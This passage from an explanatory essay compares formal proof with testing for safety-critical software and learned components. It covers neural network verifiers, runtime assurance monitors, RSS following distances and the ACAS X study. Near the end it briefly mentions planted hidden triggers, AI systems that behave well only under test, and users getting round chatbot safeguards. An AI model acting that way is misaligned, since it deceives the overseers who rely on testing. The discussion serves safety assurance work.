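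The engineers carried out about 150 proofs on specifications and designs written in Z, a mathematical notation. Most were careful written arguments that no machine checked in full. One proof showed that the system gives a warning whenever certain sensor values leave the permitted range. The engineers also used tools to prove more than 9,000 small claims about the code. A handful of other claims remained unproved, some because they depended on formal descriptions of hardware that nobody had.

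The Z proofs found the most faults per unit of effort, followed by system validation, integration testing, code proof, acceptance testing and unit testing, according to David Mentré in a mailing-list exchange with Ladkin (2016), *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*. The slides in *SHOLIS Analysis* report that testing still found most of the bugs, which is possible because a short phase can have the highest rate but find only a minority of the faults.

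Code proof came below two kinds of testing in this order, so the results do not show that proof is better than testing in general. Reasoning about the specification and design came clearly first, probably because it exposed mistakes before anyone had built on them. The phases also ran partly in sequence, so later ones worked on software from which earlier ones had already removed faults. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Praxis, which also owned the tools for proving the code. Ladkin adds that formal techniques have progressed since the project.

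Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton studied an air traffic information system, also built by Praxis, in *Investigating the Influence of Formal Methods* (1997), with less clear results. The finished system was reliable, but they found no compelling evidence that formal design alone had produced better code than informal design. The study provides little evidence about proof itself, because the developers had used formal methods mainly for specification and design and had done little proof.

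### Replacing tests and choosing the ones to keep

Airbus has replaced some unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time, with proofs. For parts of the A380's software, its engineers wrote down precisely what each function should do and used a tool to prove that the source code did it. In *Proof VS Testing in the Context of Safety Standards*, Galloway and Paige offer a template for justifying this kind of substitution. The justification needs care because a test can provide more evidence than its designers intended. A unit test on the aircraft's own computer runs the compiled program, so it may expose a compiler fault that a proof about the source code would miss. DO-333 requires developers to close this gap.

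The record supports using proof to remove whole classes of fault within a clearly defined scope, and testing to check the assumptions and specification on which the proof depends. The seL4 project still runs hundreds of tests for every code change. Some exercise code that the proof assumes is correct, such as cache management. Others test the specification by checking that verified operations do what the developers intended.

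Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit on the same principle. It leaves the verified code alone and concentrates on the interfaces between that code and everything else, typically a few hundred lines. The toolkit can detect 13 of the 16 faults they had found by identifying each system's assumptions and trying to violate them. A published list of assumptions like seL4's makes that work much easier, but it cannot include an assumption that nobody has noticed. Before row-hammer, few programmers would have thought to write down that memory cells do not affect their neighbours.

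## What can be proved about a neural network

A trained neural network is in one way easier to prove things about than an operating system kernel. Most networks that engineers try to verify are fixed sequences of multiplications and additions, with a few simple functions in between, and the file that stores the network describes these operations exactly. Engineers therefore need almost no extra work to produce the mathematical model, which took years for the seL4 kernel. The other gaps between a proof and a working system remain, and the hardest part is deciding what property to prove.

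The most common of the simple functions is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without such functions, a network would be one large linear formula and easy to analyse. Each ReLU adds a bend to the formula, and a network may have thousands or millions of ReLUs.

### Bounding the outputs and splitting into cases

A proof about a network normally covers a region of inputs. The region contains far too many points to try one by one, so a verification tool calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value the network can produce there. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, that computes:

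- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- y = h1 + h2 − 1

Suppose x1 is 1, x2 is 0, each can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the claim is that y stays above 0. Then x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, so x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. ReLU does not change positive numbers, so h1 and h2 lie in the same range. Since y is h1 + h2 − 1, it lies between 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and 1.2 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.4, which proves the claim for every point in the region.

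If the inputs can move by 0.3, the same calculation puts h1 and h2 between 0.4 and 1.6, and y between −0.2 and 2.2. This range includes negative numbers, so the calculation does not prove that y is never negative. In fact x2 cancels out, leaving y = 2·x1 − 1, so y stays between 0.4 and 1.6. The calculated range is too wide because h1 and h2 are bounded separately, although both depend on x2. They cannot both be 0.4 at once, because h1 reaches 0.4 only when x2 is 0.3, and h2 only when x2 is −0.3. A failed proof therefore does not show that the network has a fault.

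The tool can still prove the claim by splitting the region in half and bounding y on each half, which takes twice the work. When x2 is between −0.3 and 0, h1 is at least 0.7 and h2 is at least 0.4, so y is at least 0.1. The other half gives the same bound on y, with the bounds on h1 and h2 swapped.

Better tools carry formulas from layer to layer instead of plain numbers. A tool that records h1 as x1 − x2 and h2 as x1 + x2 finds the exact range immediately, because both ReLUs receive only positive numbers. Where a ReLU might receive either sign, the tool encloses the bend between straight lines and loses some precision. If the bounds are then too loose, it splits on that ReLU, treating "input positive" and "input negative" as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case.

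With a movement of 0.6 the claim is false, because y is −0.2 at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0. Running the network confirms this. A tool can return a proof, a counterexample or no answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which determine whether a counterexample exists, from conservative ones, which may give no answer even when the claim is true. Exact methods are much slower than conservative ones.

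### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that avoids checking most of them. The method extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, to search for an input that violates the property. It starts with values that may break some of the rules, including the rule connecting each ReLU's input to its output, and fixes these violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into cases only after it has had to correct that ReLU repeatedly (five times in the experiments).

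The team applied Reluplex to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and engineers were exploring whether 45 small networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes, could replace it. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. It takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and produces a score for each of five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out bad advice for inputs between those simulated.

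Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked some of them on dozens of networks, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 checks, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. For example, it proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead.

Thirty-five of the counterexamples concerned one property, that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The error was therefore in the property rather than the networks. The last counterexample was a genuine disagreement with the lookup table, which simulations had already shown, and the plan was to retrain the network.

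Some checks were very slow, with one property of a single network taking 50 hours. The time also depended heavily on the size of the region of inputs being checked. Around one chosen input, proving that the advice stayed the same took 6 seconds when the inputs could move by 0.01 and four hours when they could move by 0.1.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such times. Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks for a choice of true or false for each variable that makes every clause true, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when that clause is true and 0 when it is false.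 A network can add up these results for all n clauses, and the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. (A few extra ReLUs force each input to stay close to 0 or 1.)

This result applies to the worst case, and networks trained for practical tasks can be much easier to verify. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex always split on far fewer than the full 300 ReLUs.

### What tools could settle in 2026

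The standard comparison of verification tools is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a region of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

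Progress on ACAS Xu has been dramatic. The competition uses 186 problems based on the original ten properties, with a limit of just under two minutes each. Three tools settled all 186. These are α,β-CROWN's results on a selection of tasks:

| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs that can vary | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
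| Predicting power flows in an electricity grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Classifying malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
| Generating an image of a vehicle at a given distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled nearly all the problems about image generators with up to 68 million parameters, where only five inputs vary. It settled only 80% of the problems about much smaller photograph classifiers, where every pixel can change. The comparison is rough because the time limits differed and the photograph task excluded images that a basic method could verify.

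For similar reasons, the overall 94% poorly predicts how well a tool would do on an engineer's own network. Almost a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The main track includes VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the problems about it allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers for image classification have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible.

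A harder set of 60 problems came from six image classifiers trained to make proofs possible. The best result was 38 problems settled, or 63%. This training also reduces accuracy. One of the classifiers labels 84% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and for 66% of the images the tool could also prove that changing each colour value by up to 2 levels out of 255 would not alter the correct answer. For the same kind of network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures fall to 57% and 35%. A car maker might reasonably prefer a network that recognises more pedestrians, even without a proof.

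Verification tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but an assessor has nothing to check when a tool reports only that a property holds. In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can verify. Such proofs would be particularly valuable for tools like Vibecheck, the runner-up, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers list no incorrect results for Vibecheck, but its competition results are only test evidence that it works correctly.

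Many verification methods model a network in exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. When a network is close to the boundary between satisfying and violating a property, whether it satisfies the property may depend on the software that runs it. Reluplex periodically corrected its own accumulated rounding errors, but Katz and colleagues did not claim that this made its answers sound.

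An assessor should also ask how a tool reached its answer. SobolBox, another entrant, searches sampled inputs for a violation and can report that the property holds if it finds none. Its developer calls these reports "high-confidence but unsound". The reports are test results, even though the tool gives them the same label as a proof.

### Certificates based on random samples

Randomised smoothing combines proof with sampling. To classify an image, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues call this procedure the smoothed classifier. A small change to the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so an answer that led by a wide margin will remain the most common.

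Suppose that the noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, that the ordinary classifier gives the leading answer with probability at least pA, and that it gives any other answer with probability at most pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change if the total change to the image is smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

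Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual values. A total change of 1 is enough to alter one pixel by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.64. The theorem holds for any classifier, and these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger R.

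However, nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from noisy copies. Suppose there are only two possible answers, σ is 0.5, and the classifier answers "pedestrian" for every copy. The certificate then depends on how many copies there were:

| Copies, all classified as "pedestrian" | Lower limit on pA, with 99.9% confidence | R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
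| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Taking more samples enlarges the guarantee even though the network and the image stay the same. Each certificate has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound because of an unlucky sample, so someone who certifies 10,000 images should allow for about ten unsound certificates. A safety case should present pA as a test result, although the step from pA to R is a proof.

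The main advantage of smoothing is that it scales. In 2019, it was the only certified defence shown to work on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues' best classifier for a total change of 0.5 was correct on 67% of the images and certifiably correct on 49%. Their best classifier for a total change of 3 was correct on 44% and certifiably correct on 12%.

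The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the car would have to use that classifier on the road. SMIRK processes ten images a second, so 1,000 noisy copies of each would mean running the network 10,000 times a second. The usual noise also protects only against changes of limited total size. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that cover regions of other shapes.

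### Compact proofs

An engineer cannot infer from robustness how often a network is right. If the number of possible inputs is small enough, a computer can measure this by testing the network on all of them. Suppose a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. It has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, which a computer can test. With ten numbers, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible inputs, too many to test.

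A compact proof covers many inputs in one step by using knowledge of how the network works. If an analyst can show from the weights that the transformer always attends much more to larger numbers, they need to check only the least favourable combinations instead of every sequence. The proof then guarantees a minimum accuracy over all inputs.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues developed such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained on this kind of task. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of the network's mechanism, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights that fit no explanation. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and these allowances add up. This is a discouraging sign for large models, which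 have many more weights and whose mechanisms are far less well understood.

### Why perception has no specification

Unlike "the largest of four numbers", "pedestrian" has no exact definition in terms of pixels, so developers usually prove local robustness instead of correctness. They take an image that a person has labelled and prove that no change to it below some limit alters the network's answer.

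The regions these proofs cover are tiny compared with the image changes that occur on a road. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel to the left in front of a white wall, the colour values along the edge of the coat change by far more than 8 levels, so the new image is outside the region. One set of competition problems covers camera movement, which is a more natural kind of change. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree.

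Local robustness also differs from correctness. A network that answers "pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust but wrong whenever there is no pedestrian. Both a proof and a test rely on the original image's label for the correct answer. The proof extends one test result to a small region around that image, and the next image from the camera will almost certainly lie outside every region that has been proved. The 66% of CIFAR-10 images with a certified correct answer is therefore a test result, and how well it predicts the rate for new images depends on how well the test images represent them.

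A proof that covered all inputs would not depend on chosen images. Katz and colleagues tried to prove that no small change to any input could alter a network's output by more than a set amount. They succeeded only on small networks, because the method must analyse two copies of the network together over the full range of inputs.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, conclude that robustness around individual points is not evidence that the whole system is robust. They add that some vision algorithms may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, agree that such proofs cannot justify a claim about system safety by themselves, but would use them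 to support some initial confidence in a low failure rate, which operational data would then strengthen.

Zhao and colleagues' position seems more useful. Local proofs on a representative sample of images directly address the claim that slight sensor noise does not change the braking decision, but they contribute very little to the claim that the car recognises pedestrians.

### Properties that people can write down

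Properties are much easier to specify for networks whose inputs are a few meaningful quantities. The ACAS Xu networks take distance and angle as inputs, so an engineer can write "if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn". Bloomfield and colleagues likewise expect that people can state useful properties for planning, as opposed to vision.

Some of these properties cover every state in which a controller may operate, so there is no need to choose sample points. In one group of competition problems, the task is to determine whether a system that starts in a set of safe states always stays there. The networks have two to six inputs and include a model of how the controlled system moves. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

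Such a proof depends on the model of motion. In the drone problems, that model is itself a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's physics, so the proof establishes stability only for the learned model. The ACAS Xu properties concern advice, and Katz and colleagues left for future work whether following that advice avoids collisions. The proof also depends on correct inputs. In a car, the distance to a pedestrian may come from a camera and a perception network, which brings back the original problem. Developers can also leave the perception network unproved and prove something about a monitor that limits the network's effects.

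For perception, researchers have tried to replace the missing definition with another neural network. A generative model can learn to produce a camera's view from a few numbers that describe the scene. Connecting it to the network under test creates one large network that takes those numbers as inputs, so an engineer can state properties in terms of the scene. One group of competition problems does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. The property is that the steering command stays close to the result of a simple formula based on position and heading. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 problems, 59 of them with proofs.

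The image generators in the table work in a similar way. One network draws a vehicle at a requested distance, a second estimates the distance from the picture, and the property to be proved is that the two distances nearly match. α,β-CROWN found 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but they could agree because both learned the same mistake from the same training images.

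Text raises the same difficulty. In the competition's sentence problems, a language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network uses the list to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains the resulting lists, and ask for a proof that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

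Proofs based on a generative model are similarly limited, because they cover only the images the model can generate. If its training data contained no open umbrellas, a proof about every pedestrian the model can generate will probably not cover a person carrying one. Engineers can look for such omissions by measuring how closely the model can reproduce real images. That measurement is a test, and it needs images from the places where the car will drive.

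## Proofs about limits placed around a learned component

Engineers who cannot prove much about a learned controller can put a simpler mechanism between it and the machine. The mechanism passes on the controller's commands when they are safe and replaces them when they are not. The engineers then prove only that this mechanism works. Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a system of this kind saved an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and within ten seconds the aircraft had dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The unverified controller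 here was a human, but the mechanism would work the same way with a neural network.

### How the switching works

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has a primary controller that performs well but that nobody has verified, a backup controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula, which amounts to four steps:

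1. The monitor reads the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and the command from the primary controller.
2. It predicts the state one time step later if the system obeys that command.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command.

The safe set contains only states from which the backup controller can avoid an accident for ever. It is therefore smaller than the set of states in which no accident has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash.

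Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and its backup controller brakes at 4 m/s². Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres, so at this speed the car is in the safe set if the obstacle is at least 50 metres away. The monitor acts ten times a second, and the car covers 2 metres in each step. If a faulty network keeps commanding 20 m/s, the monitor allows this at 55 and 53 metres, because the car will still be at least 50 metres away after the next step. At 51 metres, another step would leave only 49, so the monitor brakes instead and the car stops 1 metre short of the obstacle.

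To prove that a system that starts in the safe set stays there, it is enough to show that each step from a state in the set leads to another state in the set. If the monitor passes the primary controller's command, the next state is in the set because the monitor has just checked that it will be. If the monitor sends the backup command, the next state is in the set because the engineers have proved that the backup controller keeps the system there.

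This argument uses no facts about the primary controller, so developers can retrain the network every week without redoing the proof. By comparison, re-verifying the seL4 kernel after one change took its team about a person-year. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that verifying the safety mechanism does not get harder as the primary controller grows more complex.

### What must hold for the proof to carry over

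The proof applies to a real vehicle only under several conditions:

- The vehicle is in the safe set when the monitor takes over responsibility for it.
- The monitor knows the true state, including where the obstacle is.
- The real vehicle moves as the model predicts, and the backup controller can do what the proof assumes.
- The monitor, the backup controller and the switch between them run correctly and on time.
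- The definition of the safe set includes every hazard that matters.

Engineers can address the fourth condition with the methods for conventional software. The third concerns the physical world. If the road is wet and the car in the example can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 67 metres to stop. The monitor will still wait until the car is 51 metres from the obstacle, and the car will hit it at nearly 10 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly. They propose using a model with a range of possible behaviour, such as any braking between 3 and 5 m/s², and a safe set that allows for the worst case in that range.

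That remedy shrinks the safe set, so the monitor overrides the primary controller more often. A weak backup controller has the same effect. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these overrides by giving the monitor several verified backup controllers to choose from. In their path-following experiments, the system stayed safe when they injected faults and when the primary controller was a network trained to imitate examples.

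Other designs adjust the primary controller's command instead of replacing it. Hobbs and colleagues value these designs for their smooth, minimal corrections. Jäger and colleagues object that the computer must solve an optimisation problem while the vehicle is moving, and that the designs can cause chattering (rapid switching back and forth).

The quality of the primary controller also still matters under runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to add to confidence in that controller, not to substitute for it. The pedestrian-braking system SMIRK shows why the last condition in the list is hard to meet. Full braking is its safe action when a pedestrian is ahead, but it can kill when the road ahead is clear and another car is close behind.

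### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of precise rules that the monitor in a driverless car can check. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They aim for a car that never causes an accident, but they do not claim that it will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from hitting it.

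The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. Suppose the following car drives at speed v and the lead car at speed w. The lead car brakes at its maximum rate, B. The following car takes time t to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, which is less than B, until it stops.

During the response time the following car covers vt + ½at² and reaches a speed of v + at. It then needs (v + at)²/(2b) to stop. The lead car stops after w²/(2B). If the two cars ever have the same speed, the lead car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the cars do not collide if the initial gap is greater than

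d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

(If d is negative, the safe distance is zero.) With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and a lead car that can brake at 8 m/s², this gives

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = about 40 metres.

The result is very sensitive to some of these numbers:

| Assumption | Safe distance (metres) |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 |
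| Lead car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 65.4 |
| Own braking is only 2 m/s² and the lead car's at most 4 | 70.5 |
| Own braking is only 2 m/s² | 95.5 |

When the gap falls below d, RSS requires a "proper response". The following car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. The gap must become unsafe before any collision, and a proper response from that moment prevents the collision. The argument has the same structure as the one for Simplex, with braking as the backup controller. The software that plans the rest of the journey can be a neural network.

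*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a machine-checked version of the proof for cars moving along a lane. It also shows that translating a verified model into code preserves the model's safety proof, and that a failure found by testing the code of an unverified model points to a mistake in that model.

The theorem guarantees safety only if the real cars stay within its assumed parameters. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rule assumed 8, a car following at 40 metres can hit it at 6 m/s. If the following car's own brakes manage only 2 m/s² on a wet road, it can hit the lead car at about 15 m/s, or 53 km/h, even though it kept the rule's "safe" distance throughout. The following car can measure its own brakes but cannot know the lead car's true limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the lead car exceeds the assumed limit. They add that assuming a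 very high limit makes the car extremely defensive, because it must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the values, which seems right because the choice trades traffic flow against risk to other people and can't be settled by proof.

The following car must also detect the lead car and estimate its distance and speed. If the perception network misses the lead car, the monitor has no gap to check and never applies the formula.

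### The ACAS X study

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing for large aircraft. It advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, and belongs to the same family as ACAS Xu, the system for unmanned aircraft whose prototype neural networks Katz and colleagues analysed. Its core is a table of scores for each possible advisory. An optimisation program computed the scores using a large penalty for near collisions and a small one for disturbing the pilot. No programmer wrote them, so the table is hard to review for much the same reason as a trained network. It is also too big for a direct proof.

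In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) began with a proof that did not depend on the table. For each advisory, they worked out a region of positions and speeds in which following it keeps the other aircraft, the intruder, from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They then used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion, to prove that no such near collision can occur as long as every advisory is given inside its own region.

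The proof assumes that the aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal velocity and that the intruder does not change its vertical speed. It also assumes that the pilot starts to comply within a set delay, normally five seconds for a first advisory, and accelerates hard enough. Jeannin and colleagues note that the restrictions on the aircraft's motion weaken the guarantee.

Next, they compared the regions with a development version of the table at up to 648 billion stored states, which took a computer cluster about eight days. A state counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the proved condition while another available advisory met it. They found about 15 billion counterexamples, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration.

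Most of these were not obviously dangerous. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory, to avoid alarming the pilot, and strengthens it later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues proved a second condition, which accepts an advisory if a later one can still correct it. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million. Some of the remaining ones may be harmless, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The counts also give every stored state equal weight, however rarely aircraft encounter it, so they cannot be converted into an accident rate.

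In one counterexample to the first condition, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder 600 feet higher, which is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If both carry on, the climbing aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the intruder in 20 seconds. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys immediately will level off and pass about 30 feet below the intruder, unless the system changes its advice in time.

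The ACAS X developers had independently found this behaviour in simulation tests and were already correcting it, so the example does not show that proof finds faults that testing misses. The advantage of the proved regions is that they cover all trajectories in the model and engineers can reuse them for each new version of the table.

Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. ACAS X interpolates between the stored states, and they proved nothing about the interpolated values. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. The theorem in effect served as a test oracle, determining whether each of billions of answers was acceptable. Testers of learned systems usually lack such an oracle.

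*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later relaxed one of the assumptions by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder's pilot makes independent decisions. The safe regions have also been reused, as intended. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the original theorem to derive safety for a second formulation of the region, one that a computer can check directly against the table.

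### The case for trusting learned components as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make this approach a principle for designing whole systems. They argue that high confidence in a critical component requires understanding its behaviour almost completely, which is impossible for a learned component. Designers should therefore trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards, some of which engineers can build and assure by conventional means. The alternative is to seek assurance for the learned component itself, as with the proofs about neural networks. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object that attention is shifting from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider the opposite of what is required.

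A guard also needs accurate information about its surroundings. Auto GCAS can compare the aircraft's path with a stored map because terrain does not move, but a driverless car has to detect other road users as they move, and it normally relies on machine learning to do so. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the accuracy of a world model built this way cannot be assured. A guard that applies RSS typically uses the same world model as the system it guards. If that model leaves out a motorcycle, the planner will not avoid it and the guard will not intervene.

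A second perception system could help if it fails in different situations from the first. Suppose the main system misses one vehicle in 1,000 and a guard with its own radar also misses one in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss only one vehicle in a million. But heavy spray, or an unusual trailer absent from both sets of training data, could make both fail. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish between guards that engineers can assure and those they cannot. An unassured guard may still prevent many accidents, but the safety case cannot rest on a proof about it.

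A safety argument based on these proofs is strongest for machines that can sense danger by simple means, such as a robot arm that stops when someone breaks a light beam. On a public road, it only reduces the number of learned components that have to be trusted. The planner no longer needs to be trusted to keep a safe distance, but some perception system must still detect the car ahead, and its failure rate has to be estimated by testing.

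### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. Their proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof or other quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

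RSS is a small example of the same arrangement. Its world model consists of two cars with limits on braking and acceleration, its specification is that the following car does not hit the lead car, and a proof by induction serves as the verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could plant a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find by testing. A system might also detect features that occur only in tests and behave well only then. They use bridge building to show what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade with a deeper understanding of engineering.

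The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model for an open environment. A proof about two braking cars needs only five or six numbers, whereas a proof that an AI system will not harm anyone needs a definition of harm and a model of how people, companies and other machines react to what the system does. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. Bloomfield and Rushby's doubts about learned perception also apply here, since a system that learns its world model from data may learn it wrongly.

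The proposal answers this objection in several ways. The guarantee can cover a set of models rather than a single one, even when nobody can say how probable each model is. A model can also deliberately allow for more than will happen, instead of predicting what will. RSS, for example, allows for any braking by the lead car up to 8 m/s². Where a proof is infeasible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an upper limit on the probability of harm. They add that tests also rest on strong assumptions. A million safe miles are weaker evidence if other drivers later become more aggressive around driverless cars.

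The second answer is the most important, and it works well where physics sets the limits. A car can brake only so hard, so allowing for the worst case still leaves room to drive. No comparable limit applies to what someone might do after reading a chatbot's advice. If the world model allows for every possible reaction, the verifier can prove almost no answer harmless. If it excludes some reactions, the guarantee depends on people not reacting in those ways. RSS requires a similar choice about how hard to assume the lead car can brake, but that assumption can start from a measured limit.

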